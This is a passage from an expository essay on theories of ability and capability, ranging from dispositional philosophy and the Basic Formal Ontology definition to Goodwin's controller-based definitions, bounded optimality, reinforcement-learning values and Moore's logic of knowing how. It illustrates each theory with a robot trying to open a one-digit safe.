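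The view deals well with masks. An acrobat on a rocking boat would fall if she tried to do a handstand, so the conditional analysis implies that she can't do one. If her ability is a disposition, the boat only masks it, and she still has it. This suits general abilities better than specific ones, because the acrobat doesn't seem to have a specific ability to do a handstand while she is on the boat. Ann Whittle objects in *Dispositional Abilities* (2010) that free will may require the ability to act otherwise in the agent's actual situation.

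In *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Clarke examines Vihvelin's detailed version, which combines Lewis's repair with the idea of a sufficient share of cases. It concerns narrow abilities, the ones that exact duplicates share. The agent must have an intrinsic property that, together with trying, would cause it to do the thing in a suitable proportion of the test cases in which it tries and keeps the property for long enough. A test case for riding a bicycle includes a bicycle and somewhere to ride it, and excludes bullies waiting to knock the rider off. Clarke points out that this doesn't explain ability in other terms, because we seem to need to know which ability we are testing for before we can say which interferences to exclude.

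The clause about keeping the property also causes trouble. Sam has a loose nerve bundle between his brain and his right shoulder. It is still connected, but if he tried to raise his arm, it would disconnect and the arm wouldn't move. Surely he can't raise his arm, yet he appears to have the ability under Vihvelin's definition, because he has a property, connected nerves, and if he tried *and kept it*, his arm would go up. The clause that dealt with the finkish wire excludes exactly what is wrong with Sam, which is that his nerves disconnect when he tries. The same problem arises for a robot arm whose cable falls out every time the motor starts, which an engineer would hardly certify.

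A woman in a coma poses the same problem here as for the conditional analysis, because she would raise her arm if she tried. Fara answered that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it can't be in. He said a rubber ball nailed to a wall has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Critics reply that salt sealed in an unbreakable container would then not be soluble. Vihvelin answers that the woman has lost the ability if the coma disables the mechanism that leads from trying to moving, but that if it only stops her from trying, she is in a sense able to raise her arm and merely unable to try.

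Vetter and Jaster respond by imagining a stranger coma, which prevents all mental states but leaves intact every mechanism that leads from one to the next. The woman in this coma keeps all the dispositions she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, but in a legitimate sense she can't do the sum. They conclude that a disposition can exist without ever receiving an input, whereas an agent with an ability must be able to supply the input itself. This matters more for a robot that has to start work unprompted than for a pocket calculator, which gets its input from a user.

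An agent who has an ability and can try to exercise it may still lack a disposition to succeed when trying. Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he almost always fails when he tries, and Vetter and Jaster think a disposition has to show itself more reliably than that. Similarly, a composer may get her best idea in the shower after months of fruitless trying. Some theorists of knowledge instead treat an ability as a disposition to do a thing successfully when one does it at all. That removes trying from the account, but it makes many abilities trivial. Bolt would count as able to run 100 metres in under five seconds, which he cannot do, because if he ever did it he would certainly have succeeded. Vetter (2019) argues in *Are abilities dispositions?* that both approaches fail as general accounts of ability.

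Clarke also doubts that dispositions can make it *up to* an agent what it does. Whether a vase breaks depends on how hard it is hit, how fragile it is, and perhaps chance, none of which is up to the vase. Our dispositions are far more complicated, but Clarke thinks we still need an argument that the extra complexity is enough. This is a serious objection to a theory of free will, but it doesn't matter if we only want to know what a machine can do.

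### A definition for databases

Hospitals, factories and armies keep records of what their people and equipment can do, but they define "capability" in different ways. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition to make such records consistent. It builds on Basic Formal Ontology, a standard list of very general categories, such as "object" and "process", which some 600 open-source projects use. The realisation of a disposition is the process in which the disposition shows itself. The paper defines a capability as a disposition in whose realisation some organism or group of organisms has or had an interest.

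The definition doesn't require trying, so it applies easily to a motorcycle or a tree. The comatose woman keeps the capability to raise her arm as long as the machinery for raising it is intact. The ontologists also use "disposition" loosely, so that a disposition can manifest more or less well. Anthony Chemero had argued that abilities can't be dispositions, because abilities sometimes fail in the right conditions and dispositions never do. Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues reply in *Capabilities*, a forerunner with the same definition, that Chemero is using a narrower notion of disposition.

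To decide whether something is a disposition, Beverley and colleagues ask whether its bearer must change physically to gain or lose it. A steel blade can't lose its ability to cut softer metals unless the steel changes, and a student who learns to program in C++ undergoes a change in her brain. But an assistant professor can gain tenure when someone signs a document, without changing physically herself. Tenure is therefore a *role*, which depends on circumstances outside its bearer. The test also separates capability from permission. Someone who stands in for a sick manager may have "the capability to issue orders", but only in the sense of having the authority, a sense Beverley and colleagues set aside.

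### What it takes to have an interest

An interest here is a stake in something, and has nothing to do with curiosity. People have an interest in keeping their own neighbourhood clean, but not in keeping passing asteroids clean. Beverley and colleagues treat "has an interest in" as a primitive relation, one that they don't define in other terms, but they give three conditions that it must meet. Something has an interest in a process only if:

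1. it is an organism or a group of organisms;
2. the process realises a disposition of some material thing, and may causally influence the organism or group, or the other way round;
3. the process contributes to its survival and reproduction, or to the realisation of its goals.

None of this requires awareness. A nematode worm has an interest in surviving, and people have an interest in their pancreas making insulin even if they don't know they have one. Someone with a goal, by contrast, must have at least a minimal plan for reaching it and some disposition, however weak, to carry out the plan.

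Merrell and colleagues had instead given rules for how interests arise. An organism has an interest in whatever its parts evolved to do, and people with a plan have an interest in every process the plan prescribes. Anyone or anything with an interest in an outcome also has an interest in whatever helps bring it about. A cyclist who wants to ride in the Tour de France therefore has an interest in her tyre beads working, even if she has never heard of them.

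These generous rules count an enormous number of dispositions as capabilities. Merrell and colleagues accept this, and add that a lubricant has the capability to silence a squeaky hinge even if the door's owner doesn't know it would help. The 2024 paper is stricter. It takes the owner's interest to be in silencing *this* hinge by means within her causal reach, so a lubricant that merely exists somewhere in the world doesn't qualify. Presumably a can in her garage would qualify, but an identical can at the bottom of the sea would not.

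### Functions, and the life of a capability

In Basic Formal Ontology, a function is a disposition that explains why its bearer exists. The heart exists because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, and toasters exist because people wanted a way to make toast. Every function is also a capability, because it serves an interest. An organism has an interest in its evolved functions because its survival or reproduction depends on them, and a designer has an interest in the functions they design.

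Not every capability is a function. A flathead screwdriver has the function of driving screws. It also has a disposition to open paint cans, which nobody made it for. Once people have an interest in opening cans with it, this disposition becomes a capability but not a function. Likewise, a pilot has the capability to fly a plane, though flying planes isn't her function. The distinction is useful for trained AI systems because they often turn out to have skills that their developers never planned, and these can be capabilities without being functions.

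A capability can begin when something acquires a new disposition that serves an interest, as when someone sharpens a stick to roast marshmallows. It can also begin when an organism acquires an interest in a disposition that already exists. Merrell and colleagues give the example of the drug remdesivir, assuming that it works against COVID-19. All existing batches gained the capability to treat the disease when the disease appeared, although the drug itself had not changed.

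This seems to conflict with the test of physical change, since nothing happened to the drug. Beverley and colleagues reply that something did change, because the disposition gained a relation to an organism. The reply is consistent, but it means that exact duplicates can differ in their capabilities, though not in their narrow abilities. If someone has an interest in what one of two identical sticks can do, that stick may have a capability that the other lacks.

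Losing a capability is harder. According to Beverley and colleagues, a disposition that has become a capability remains one for as long as the disposition exists, even if everyone loses interest. A working Betamax player still has the capability to play Betamax tapes, whether or not anyone wants to watch them. An undamaged heater keeps its function even inside a block of concrete, which is a mask like the foam around the glass. The heater loses its function only by breaking beyond repair.

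Merrell and colleagues adopted this rule of permanence to keep functions inside the class of capabilities. The rule also keeps the theory closer to its own test for dispositions, the formal description in Basic Formal Ontology, which requires a physical change in the bearer only when a disposition ends. Under the rule, a capability can begin without such a change, but it can't end without one.

### Code, tumours and machines with goals

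A computer program is a pattern that people can copy from one machine to another, and it has no material parts. Only material things have dispositions in this scheme, so program code has no capabilities. Yet people often talk about what software can do. Beverley and colleagues argue that "software tool" can mean either the code or hardware with the code installed, and the hardware does have capabilities. "This algorithm can play chess" is then shorthand for a claim about machines that run it. Installing a program changes the physical state of a computer's memory, so the computer's new capability passes the test. On this view, a trained model has to include some hardware to have capabilities.

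A tumour can also have capabilities. If a man with a cancerous brain tumour has enemies who want him dead, they have an interest in what the tumour is disposed to do, so the tumour has the capability to kill him. Merrell and colleagues admit that this seems counter-intuitive, but they accept it because people's goals often conflict, and the 2024 paper accepts it too. Beverley and colleagues make a similar point about a man without a conscience who is willing to kill. His lack of a conscience is a capability from the standpoint of a drug cartel's private army, though not from ours.

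Suppose a computer system is disposed to reveal its users' passwords when someone types a certain odd phrase. The users don't want this, and no thief has yet formed a plan that it would help. Under the definition, the system doesn't have the *capability* to reveal passwords until somebody has an interest in its doing so. A person checking the system for dangers would want to know about the disposition well before then, and would do better to ignore the clause about interests.

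The definition also excludes the interests of machines. Suppose a robot in an abandoned mine sets itself the goal of stacking stones, plans how to do it and learns to do it well. It has a plan and a disposition to carry it out, which is what Beverley and colleagues require of someone with a goal. But it isn't an organism, so its goal creates no interest. If no person or animal ever had an interest in the stacking, the robot has no capability to stack stones. If a farmer then wants a stone wall, the robot gains the capability, although nothing about the robot has changed.

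This is hard to accept when an agent chooses its own goals, but it rarely matters in practice because designers and users usually supply an interest. Merrell and colleagues allow that "organism" may need to be read charitably to cover the inhabitants of distant planets. Someone could also extend the word to robots, but they would then have to say which machines have their own goals.

### The key and the lock

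The test of physical change assumes that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like inside. Many philosophers agree. Lewis claimed that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Sydney Shoemaker's example of his front door key is a problem for this view. The key is disposed to open the door, but if a locksmith fits a different lock, the key loses that disposition, although nothing in the key has changed.

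One reply is that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and argues that many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Her examples include an object's weight, which is lower on the Moon, and a castle's vulnerability, which increases when a friendly army leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with her. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) defends the older view that dispositions are intrinsic, as simpler and more consistent with the usual definitions of "intrinsic". Park adds that an object would still have its dispositions in a world that contained nothing else. That is persuasive for a glass but less so for the key, because that world has no front door for it to open.

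The ontologists' own examples raise the same difficulty. According to Merrell and colleagues, a car has the capability to drive its owner places, and also the more specific capability to drive her to her sister's house. If the sister moves to an island without a bridge, the car can no longer do this, though the car itself has not physically changed. By the test of physical change, a thing loses a disposition only if it physically changes, so the specific capability was never a disposition, and therefore never a capability. Merrell and colleagues could answer, as others do about the key, that the car is only capable of driving certain distances on certain kinds of road. That answer would preserve the test, but it would leave out the capability the owner cares about, which is getting her to her sister's house.

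The safe with the one-digit combination works like Shoemaker's lock. Suppose the robot always turns the dial to 7, and the owner resets the safe from 7 to 3. The robot hasn't changed, so by the test it still has the same capabilities. These can include opening safes set to 7, but not opening this particular safe. If someone then tells the robot the new digit, its memory changes physically, and it gains a disposition to turn the dial to 3 when its owner asks it to open the safe.

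## Capability as the existence of a controller that would succeed

Under Goodwin's formal definition of "capable", a robot is capable of opening the safe if some robot with the same arm would open it, however different that robot's sensors and program are. Telling the robot the safe's digit doesn't affect whether it is capable, because this changes its memory but not its arm.

### Effectors, sensors and controller

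Goodwin divides an agent into effectors, the parts it acts with; sensors, the parts it perceives with; and a controller, which chooses actions based on perceptions. The same part can be both an effector and a sensor, such as an arm with a force sensor on its end. He suggests imagining yourself as the controller, sitting at a control panel inside the agent. The lights on the panel are your only information about the outside, and the buttons are your only way of affecting it. Each pattern of lights is a *percept*, and each combination of buttons is a *command*.

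A *world* is a complete description of the environment at an instant, and a *configuration* is the same for the agent's body. Together they make up the external state $s$. Both include rates of change, such as the velocity of a thrown ball, so that the current state is enough to work out the next one. In each interval of time, four functions apply in turn:

1. *perceive* takes the external state to a percept;
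2. *control* takes the percept and the controller's memory to a command and an updated memory;
3. *effects* takes the command and the configuration to an interaction, such as a push on a block;
4. *consequence* takes the external state and the interaction to the next external state.

The framework can represent a broken body because it separates commands from interactions. For example, the command that switches on the lifting motor produces one interaction if the fuse is intact and another if it has blown.

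Every function here gives exactly one output, so Goodwin represents chance by imagining an oracle who writes down the result of every future coin flip at the beginning of time. The results become part of the starting state, but no sensor may reveal them before the coin lands. This lets us compare two agents on the same flips. *PEGASUS* (2013), which presents a method for finding good controllers, uses the same technique to turn a problem with random events into one where only the starting state is random. Goodwin also models noisy sensors by letting the hidden part of the state determine the noise. This needs care, because a sensor whose "noise" matched the coin flips would predict them.

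### Successful, perceptive and capable

Let $K$ be a controller and its initial memory, $P$ the *perceive* function of the agent's sensors, and $E$ the *effects* function of its effectors. Together they produce a single chronicle, $h(K,P,E,s)$, from a starting condition $s$. A task specifies the set $S_0$ of starting conditions and the set $D$ of desired chronicles. The agent performs the task from $s$ if some opening stretch of its chronicle is in $D$, written $h \in D$ in the formulas below. For a maintenance task, such as a thermostat's, $D$ must therefore contain only chronicles of the full required length, because otherwise the agent could succeed after the first instant.

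Goodwin's three properties are:

$$\text{successful:}\quad \forall s \in S_0:\ h(K,P,E,s) \in D$$

$$\text{perceptive:}\quad \exists K'\ \forall s \in S_0:\ h(K',P,E,s) \in D$$

$$\text{capable:}\quad \exists P'\ \exists K'\ \forall s \in S_0:\ h(K',P',E,s) \in D$$

An agent is successful if it performs the task from every starting condition. It is perceptive if some agent with the same sensors and effectors would succeed, even if it does not succeed itself. It is capable if some agent with the same effectors would succeed, even if that agent needs different sensors. Every successful agent is therefore perceptive, and every perceptive agent is capable.

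A perceptive agent needs one controller that works from every starting state, much as an agent in Brown's logic of ability needs one option that works in every world. Capability is a weaker requirement. If no chance events remain, we can imagine a sensor that reveals the whole starting state and a controller that looks up what to do from there. An agent is then capable if, for each starting state, *some* sequence of commands leads to success, and the sequence can differ between states. This amounts to the possibility analysis applied to one starting state at a time.

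What an agent has to perceive depends on its body. Goodwin compares a large tank with a small vehicle making the same journey. The tank can drive over bushes and rocks without sensing them, but the small vehicle needs to sense them because it might get tangled in a bush. He considers defining perceptiveness without reference to a particular body, but decides against it, partly because he would then have to say which bodies count. His definition of capability raises the same problem about sensors. The robot is capable of opening the safe if a sensor that can see through a steel door counts, but not if only ordinary cameras do.

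### The safe in numbers

These properties are all or nothing, but Goodwin's probabilities and scores give a numerical version of each. If $v$ is a chronicle's score, an agent's expected success is its average score:

$$\sum_{s \in S_0} \Pr(s)\, v\big(h(K,P,E,s)\big)$$

Its expected perceptiveness is the highest value this sum can take when we vary the controller. Its expected capability is the highest value when we vary both the controller and the sensors.

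Suppose the safe's digit is equally likely to be any of the ten, an open safe scores 1 and a shut one 0, and the robot runs a program that does nothing. The robot's expected success is 0. Its sensors give no information about the digit, so even the best controller could only guess, and the robot's expected perceptiveness is 1/10. With a sensor that read the digit and a controller that dialled it, the same arm would open the safe every time, so its expected capability is 1. The idle program accounts for 1/10 of the gap between expected capability and expected success, and the missing sensor accounts for the other 9/10.

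If the starting conditions include only safes that open on 7, a controller that always dials 7 succeeds from every one of them without perceiving anything. The robot is then perceptive, although its sensors still reveal nothing about the digit and its program still does nothing. The same is true for any other single digit, so the robot is perceptive for each of the ten safes taken separately, but not for all ten together.

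In a third case, the safe generates its digit at random *after* the robot has dialled. Only the oracle would know the digit in time, because no sensor could reveal it, so even the best possible agent with this arm would succeed only one time in ten.

| The safe's digit | Expected capability | Expected perceptiveness | Expected success of the idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already set, all ten equally likely | 1 | 1/10 | 0 |
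| Always 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picked at random after the robot dials | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 |

Expected perceptiveness is easy to calculate for a safe but hard for most robots, because there are too many controllers to try. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, found a way to put a ceiling on it. Let $q$ be the best success rate that an agent could achieve without using its sensors, and let $I$ be the information that a sensor reading carries about the state. In the simplest version of their result, for a task with a single decision, no controller can have a success rate $p$ unless:

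$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le I \qquad (p \ge q)$$

The left side measures how much a coin with probability $p$ of heads differs from one with probability $q$. For the safe with a random digit, $q$ is 1/10. A sensor that reveals nothing has $I = 0$ and a ceiling of 1/10. A sensor that reads the digit has $I = \ln 10$ and a ceiling of 1. The best controller reaches the ceiling in both cases. A sensor that shows only whether the digit is odd or even has $I = \ln 2$ and a ceiling of about 0.58, but the best controller succeeds only one time in five. We can therefore use the formula to show that a robot's sensors are too poor for a task, but not that they are good enough.

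Majumdar and colleagues also discuss a case like the safe that always opens on 7. If the obstacles in front of a drone always leave the same gap, a fixed sequence of movements will get the drone through, so even a very noisy depth sensor is enough.

### What the body allows

Goodwin's scheme helps explain why a robot fails. If the robot isn't capable, it needs new effectors. If it is capable but not perceptive, it needs new sensors, and if it is perceptive but unsuccessful, a new program is enough. The distinction matters for a rover on Mars, because engineers can send it new software but can't fit a new arm.

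Other writers divide agents in much the same way. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter of an AI textbook, describes an agent as a body and a controller. Sifakis separates "capabilities", which make an action physically or procedurally feasible, from "competencies", which are reasoning abilities. For him, a car's acceleration is a capability, and a chess program's skill at judging positions is a competency.

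The idea of capability as what a better controller could achieve is older than Goodwin's report. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) represented the world as a set of simple machines that send one another signals. To find out what a machine can do, they replaced its output signals with others and considered what those would bring about. In their example, one machine sends numbers to another, which adds them up from 0. The first machine always sends a 2 and then 1s, so the total runs 2, 3, 4 and never equals 1. But the first machine *can* make the total 1, because the total would be 1 if it sent a 1 first.

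Whether a man can do something depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some motion of his joints would carry him over it. If we cut where the nerves meet the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. If we cut there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, although he could dial those digits. They conclude that no single notion of "can" is best.

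Goodwin's cut is similar to the one at the nerves, because the commands in his definition go straight to the motors. By that definition, a robot with sufficiently delicate hands is capable of heart surgery before anyone has written a program for it. This sense of "capable" is useful to an engineer choosing between robot arms, but being capable in this sense is not a good reason to let the robot perform surgery.

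### Limits on computing

Goodwin puts no limit on the imagined controller's speed or memory. The controller could contain a table with the best move for every chess position, so by his definition a robot that can move chess pieces is capable of playing perfect chess. He notes that thinking takes time, so an agent with an accurate model of the world may find a good plan only after the deadline. This delay can make an actual agent fail, but it doesn't affect whether the agent counts as capable.

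Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* adds the missing limit by considering only the programs that a given machine can run. It scores each program by what it achieves given the time the machine takes to run it. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of these programs would score best against grandmasters under tournament rules. It wouldn't play perfect chess, because a program that searched every line to the end would lose on time.

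Suppose, using Russell and Subramanian's numbers, that a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the best it can score with them is 0.5. On a computer twice as fast, the slowest procedure would finish in 3.5 seconds and the machine could score 0.7. The faster computer doesn't change the machine's capability in Goodwin's scheme, but it does under Russell and Subramanian's limit, which counts the computer as part of the body. Counting it that way seems right for most purposes. Their limit doesn't require anyone to have found the best program, and they admit that they can't identify the best one for chess.

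### Policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and researchers call its rule for choosing actions a policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, defines the optimal value of a state as the highest expected reward that any policy could collect from there on:

$$v_*(s) = \max_\pi v_\pi(s)$$

This resembles Goodwin's expected capability, but the agent here includes less. The chapter treats anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and sensors. Maximising over policies therefore keeps the motors and sensors fixed, and the result corresponds to expected perceptiveness.

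For this to hold, the "state" that the policy receives must contain only what the sensors reveal. In the chapter's basic setting, one policy is always best from every state, because it receives the state and can respond differently to each. If the safe's digit were part of that state, one policy would open all ten safes, and the optimal value would equal the robot's expected capability of 1. If the policy receives only what the robot perceives, the optimal value is 1/10.

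Researchers also have some choice about where to draw the agent's boundary. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that they can treat a preprocessing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and that optimal values depend on which they choose. Suppose some software shrinks a camera's images before the policy receives them. Every policy has to work with the small images if the software is part of the environment, but a better controller could use the full ones if the software is part of the agent.

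### Agents that only write text

Under Goodwin's definition, a program whose only effector is text on a screen is capable of any task that some text would accomplish. It counts as capable of proving any theorem whose proof fits on the screen, and of typing a stranger's password at the first attempt. So does a program that only ever prints "hello", as long as its screen can show the same characters. If both programs also receive the same typed input, they are equally perceptive. They differ only in their controllers, so "capable" can't distinguish which is better at proving theorems. "Successful" does separate them, but it describes only what each program does as it stands, not what it could do if someone phrased the question better.

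Suppose the task is to say whether White can force a win from one particular chess position. If one controller always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them is right without reading the question. The safe that always opens on 7 has the same problem. A fixed answer no longer works if the starting conditions include every chess position, but the program is still perceptive, because the position is in its input and the imagined controller has unlimited computation.

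The definition does exclude some capabilities, such as lifting a box for a program that outputs only text, unless a person or a machine acts on that text. A program that receives only typed words may be capable of naming the animal in a photograph, since the name is text, without being perceptive enough to do it, since it can't receive the photograph.

### Impossible and inevitable tasks

Goodwin also classifies tasks by how all possible agents would fare at them. A task is inconsistent if, from at least one starting condition, no course of events would count as success. His example is being in two places at once. The strict version of the thermostat's task is also inconsistent if the room may start too cold.

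A task can be consistent but still unachievable in Goodwin's sense, because no single possible agent would succeed in every case. Suppose an aeroplane has crashed, on land or at sea, and the task is to recover its flight recorder. If the only possible agents are walking robots and submarines, each can succeed in only one of the two cases. The task becomes achievable only if we add a walking submarine to the possible agents. Opening the safe that picks its digit after the robot dials is also consistent but unachievable, because no agent could perceive what it needs to know.

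A task is independent if, from each starting condition, either every agent succeeds or none does. An example is getting a particular star to explode at a particular time, which no agent can affect. A task that is both independent and achievable, such as getting the sun to rise tomorrow, is inevitable.

Under Goodwin's definition, every agent is capable of an inevitable task, because every agent succeeds at it. A thermostat, for example, is capable of getting the sun to rise. This is harmless as a convention, but a sunrise is no evidence of what the thermostat's effectors can do, because the sun would have risen regardless. McCarthy and Hayes separately say that a machine *caused* a result if changing its output would have prevented it. We could exclude inevitable tasks by adding a similar condition to capability, requiring that some controller with the same effectors would fail.

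Watering a lawn while it is raining is a less extreme case. Goodwin calls it a default task because an agent can achieve it by doing nothing but could also spoil it, for instance by holding a large umbrella over the grass. A robot with a hose and no umbrella can't keep the rain off, so on a wet day it would fail the added condition even though its hose works. A test of whether the hose makes a difference has to include dry days among its starting conditions.

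## Knowing how: capability and the agent's knowledge

Planning programs in AI have usually assumed that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform some action that would achieve it. By that standard, anyone with working fingers can open any combination safe, because the right combination is no harder to dial than a wrong one. Robert C. Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, proposed that the agent must also know which action to take. (This Moore is a computer scientist, not the G. E. Moore of the conditional analysis.)

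### Knowing which action to take

Moore describes knowledge with possible worlds. An agent knows whatever is true in every world that, for all it knows, might be the actual one. For the robot at the safe, these worlds fall into ten groups, one for each digit.

A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) sets out the 1977 definition as:

$$\text{Can}(a,\varphi) \iff \exists c\ \text{Know}\big(a,\ \text{Res}(\text{Do}(a,c),\varphi)\big)$$

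Here $\text{Do}(a,c)$ is the event of agent $a$ carrying out command $c$, and $\text{Res}(e,\varphi)$ means that the event $e$ is possible and $\varphi$ would be true after it. An agent can therefore achieve a goal if there is a command that it knows would achieve the goal.

It matters that "there is" comes before "know". In an example adapted from Quine, "Ralph knows that someone is a spy" may mean only that Ralph knows spies exist, which is true of most people. It may also mean that there is a particular person whom Ralph knows to be a spy. The safe allows the same two readings:

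$$K\,\exists d\ (\text{dialling } d \text{ opens the safe})$$

$$\exists d\ K\,(\text{dialling } d \text{ opens the safe})$$

The robot knows that some digit opens the safe, so the upper formula is true. But there is no digit that it knows will open the safe, so the lower formula, which Moore's definition requires, is false. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), which covers several newer logics of knowledge, calls the upper reading *de dicto* and the lower one *de re*. It warns that adding a knowledge operator to a logic of strategies can yield the *de dicto* reading when we want the *de re* one.

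Brown's logic of ability also begins with "there is an option", but doesn't specify which worlds the option has to work in. Moore's definition requires it to work in every world that the agent can't rule out.

The robot does know that dialling *the combination* would open the safe, which might seem to be enough. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, deals with this by including the description of the action in the definition. For a simple action, an agent can achieve $P$ by performing ACT if:

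$$\exists x\ \text{KNOW}\big(a,\ x = \text{ACT} \land \text{RES}(\text{DO}(a,\text{ACT}),P)\big)$$

"Dialling the combination" describes dialling 7 in some of the robot's worlds and dialling 3 in others, so there is no single action $x$ that the robot knows to be dialling the combination. "Dialling 7" describes the same action in every world, and philosophers call such an expression a rigid designator. Moore compares a rigid designator for an action to a computer program, because the agent can execute it as it stands.

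The same analysis covers phone numbers, passwords and ordinary commands. A robot that can move blocks may be unable to obey "move my favourite block back to its original position" because it doesn't know which movement that is. One advantage of the theory is that nobody has to list the knowledge each action requires. For example, putting one block on another requires knowing where both are, and this follows from defining the action as moving the hand to one location, grasping the block, moving to the other location and letting go.

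Moore requires knowledge, not just belief, because the action must really have the intended effect. But this reason supports only a requirement of true belief.

If the robot acts on a 7 in its memory, the safe opens whether the 7 got there by accident or because the robot took care to find out the number.

The theory also assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Moore compares this assumption to ignoring friction in physics. Suppose the robot knows that the safe's digit is the trillionth decimal of pi. That digit follows from the definition of pi, so under the theory the robot knows it and can open the safe, however slow its computer is.

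### Finding out first

Someone who has the combination on a piece of paper can open the safe without knowing the combination at the start. For plans with several steps, Moore therefore adds a second way to satisfy the definition. The agent must know what to do first, and know that it will then be able to achieve the goal by following the rest of the plan.

Suppose the robot has a card that it knows shows the right digit. Moore calls reading the card an informative action, because the agent knows more about the resulting situation than it could have predicted. If the robot reads a 7, it can rule out every world except those in which it has just read the card and the card shows 7. Before reading the card, the robot doesn't know which digit it will see, but it knows that reading the card will tell it which digit to dial. It can therefore open the safe by reading the card and dialling that digit.

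The robot must also know how the card relates to the safe. Moore makes this point with litmus paper. An agent can use it to learn whether a solution is acid only if the agent knows that the test took place and how the colour depends on acidity.

The robot also learns from dialling a wrong digit, since that rules the digit out, but it has no second try in which to use the information. If the safe allowed ten tries, the robot could open it without any card, because it would know a sequence, 0 to 9, that was certain to include the right digit.

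### The sprinter

Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer (1993) object in *A Logic of Capabilities* that Moore ignores the agent's physical and mental condition. In their example, an athlete wants to win the Olympic 100 metres. He knows that he will win if he runs fastest, and he knows what running fastest involves. They think Moore's theory therefore implies that he can win, even if he is slow.

Moore can reasonably answer that RES requires the event to be possible. If the athlete can't outrun his rivals, the event of his running fastest can't happen, and the definition isn't satisfied. "Run fastest" is also a poor candidate for a rigid designator, since the speed it requires depends on who else is racing. But RES combines the possibility of an action with its result, and there are good reasons to keep them separate. A coach may want to say both that running 100 metres in 9.7 seconds would win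 this race and that this athlete can't do it.

The logic of van der Hoek and colleagues has a separate operator for each part:

- $K_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$.
- $[do_i(\alpha)]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ will be true if $i$ performs $\alpha$.
- $A_i\alpha$ means that $i$ is able to perform $\alpha$.

The middle operator doesn't imply that the agent can perform the action. If $\alpha$ has no possible outcome, $[do_i(\alpha)]\varphi$ is true for every $\varphi$, so a plan also needs the ability operator. Van der Hoek and colleagues require that if an agent is able to perform an action, performing it has some possible outcome. They don't require the reverse, so an action can have a definite result in a world where the agent isn't able to perform it.

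### Sequences and choices

An action in this logic is a program, which may contain sequences, choices, tests and loops. For a sequence, written with a semicolon, the rule is:

$$A_i(\alpha_1;\alpha_2) \leftrightarrow A_i\alpha_1 \land [do_i(\alpha_1)]A_i\alpha_2$$

To be able to perform two actions in sequence, an agent must be able to perform the first now and the second *after* the first. A robot with little charge left may be able to lift a box or climb the stairs, but not do one after the other. A robot with a flat battery may be able to recharge and then lift the box, even though it can't lift the box now.

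For a choice, written with a plus sign, ability and result follow different rules:

$$A_i(\alpha_1+\alpha_2) \leftrightarrow A_i\alpha_1 \lor A_i\alpha_2$$

$$[do_i(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)]\varphi \leftrightarrow [do_i(\alpha_1)]\varphi \land [do_i(\alpha_2)]\varphi$$

An agent is able to perform "one action or the other" if it is able to perform at least one of them, but the choice secures a result only if each action would secure it. These rules give the right answer about guessing. The robot is able to dial "0 or 1 or … or 9", but doing so doesn't secure an open safe, because nine of the ten digits leave it shut.

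### Can, Cannot and neither

The logic combines the three operators in a predicate for what an agent knows it can achieve:

$$\text{Can}_i(\alpha,\varphi) = K_i\big([do_i(\alpha)]\varphi \land A_i\alpha\big)$$

The agent must know both that the action would achieve the goal and that it is able to perform the action. Van der Hoek and colleagues include the second condition because an agent that is unaware of an ability won't use it in its plans. They also define a predicate for what the agent knows it can't achieve by an action:

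$$\text{Cannot}_i(\alpha,\varphi) = K_i\big(\neg[do_i(\alpha)]\varphi \lor \neg A_i\alpha\big)$$

Cannot is stronger than the negation of Can, because an agent may not know whether an action would work. The table applies both predicates to dialling 7 with the goal of opening a safe.

| What the robot knows | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Its arm works, but it doesn't know the digit | No | No |
| Its arm works and the digit is 7 | Yes | No |
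| Its arm works and the digit is 3 | No | Yes |
| Its arm is jammed | No | Yes |
| The digit is 7, but it doesn't know whether its arm works | No | No |

The original robot is in the top row, and would be there for any other digit too. For each of the ten actions, it does not know whether that action will work.

Conditional programs are a problem for this definition, however. Consider the program "if the digit is 0, dial 0; otherwise, if it is 1, dial 1", and so on up to 9. This program opens the safe in every world the robot can't rule out. Under the rule for conditionals, an agent is able to perform the program if it is able to perform whichever branch applies, and the robot is able to dial every digit. The robot knows all this, so by the definition it can open the safe with the program, although it has no way to carry the program out.

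This happens because a test in this logic checks whether a condition is true, not whether the agent can tell. Van der Hoek and colleagues mention an alternative in which an agent can perform a test only if it knows whether the condition holds, which would exclude the robot's program. Moore's 1985 theory instead treats the program as a description of an action, and avoids the problem because the robot doesn't know which action the program describes.

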